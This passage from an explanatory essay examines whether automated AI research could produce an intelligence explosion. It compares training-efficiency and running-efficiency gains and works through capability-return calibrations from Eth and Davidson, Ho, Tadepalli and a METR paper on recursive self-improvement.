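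Most published efficiency gains describe training, but the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run them, so these gains can't always be put straight into the models. Eth and Davidson explain that a method that lets a smaller model do the same work reduces training compute more than running compute, because the smaller model also needs less training text. If all progress were of this kind, Ho's 10× yearly gain in training efficiency would mean only a 3.2× yearly gain in running efficiency, and the implied returns would fall from 2.7 to 1.3. Other improvements, such as distillation, reduce running compute more than training compute. Eth and Davidson expect the two kinds of efficiency to grow at roughly similar rates overall, but there is little evidence for this.

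A developer also can't use the same training improvement twice, once to save compute and once to get a better model. An explosion would need faster training and better models, so the gains would have to cover both.

Capability rises much less dramatically than efficiency. Ho's efficiency gain of five orders of magnitude (100,000-fold), if it all applied to training, would add 1.9 capability units at a scaling slope of 0.168. That is about 46 ECI points, or a little over three years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Getting that much progress in one year would still be an extraordinary acceleration. The calculation assumes that the slope stays the same far beyond any existing model.

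Capability gains can't substitute for efficiency gains either. A more capable model may do tasks that no number of weaker copies could, but it doesn't provide more chips to run copies on. In Tadepalli's model, the fixed-compute gain therefore enters only the capability condition, as the growth in time horizons that comes from better methods. Tadepalli uses 2.4× a year for this growth. Ho and colleagues' 0.3 units a year corresponds to about 3×, which would raise the capability returns from 3.45 to 4.3. Across their full range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, the returns would range from 1.4 to 7.2 (calculated here with the other inputs unchanged).

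If the rest of the calibration is right, the fixed-compute gain is already large enough for an explosion, and whether automated research would accelerate depends on how fast the compute needed to run AI falls.

A more direct approach is to measure how research responds to better AI. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduces a paper by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists that works through simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. Tadepalli says that Cunningham and colleagues also separate capability from efficiency, but focus on measuring overall percentage responses instead of deriving them from a model of individual tasks. Their approach requires fewer assumptions but makes less use of historical data. Companies would have to supply new measurements, and current ones come from a period of rapid growth in compute. For example, METR's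 estimate that progress at Anthropic has sped up 1.9× doesn't show how much of that speedup would remain if the company's supply of chips were fixed.
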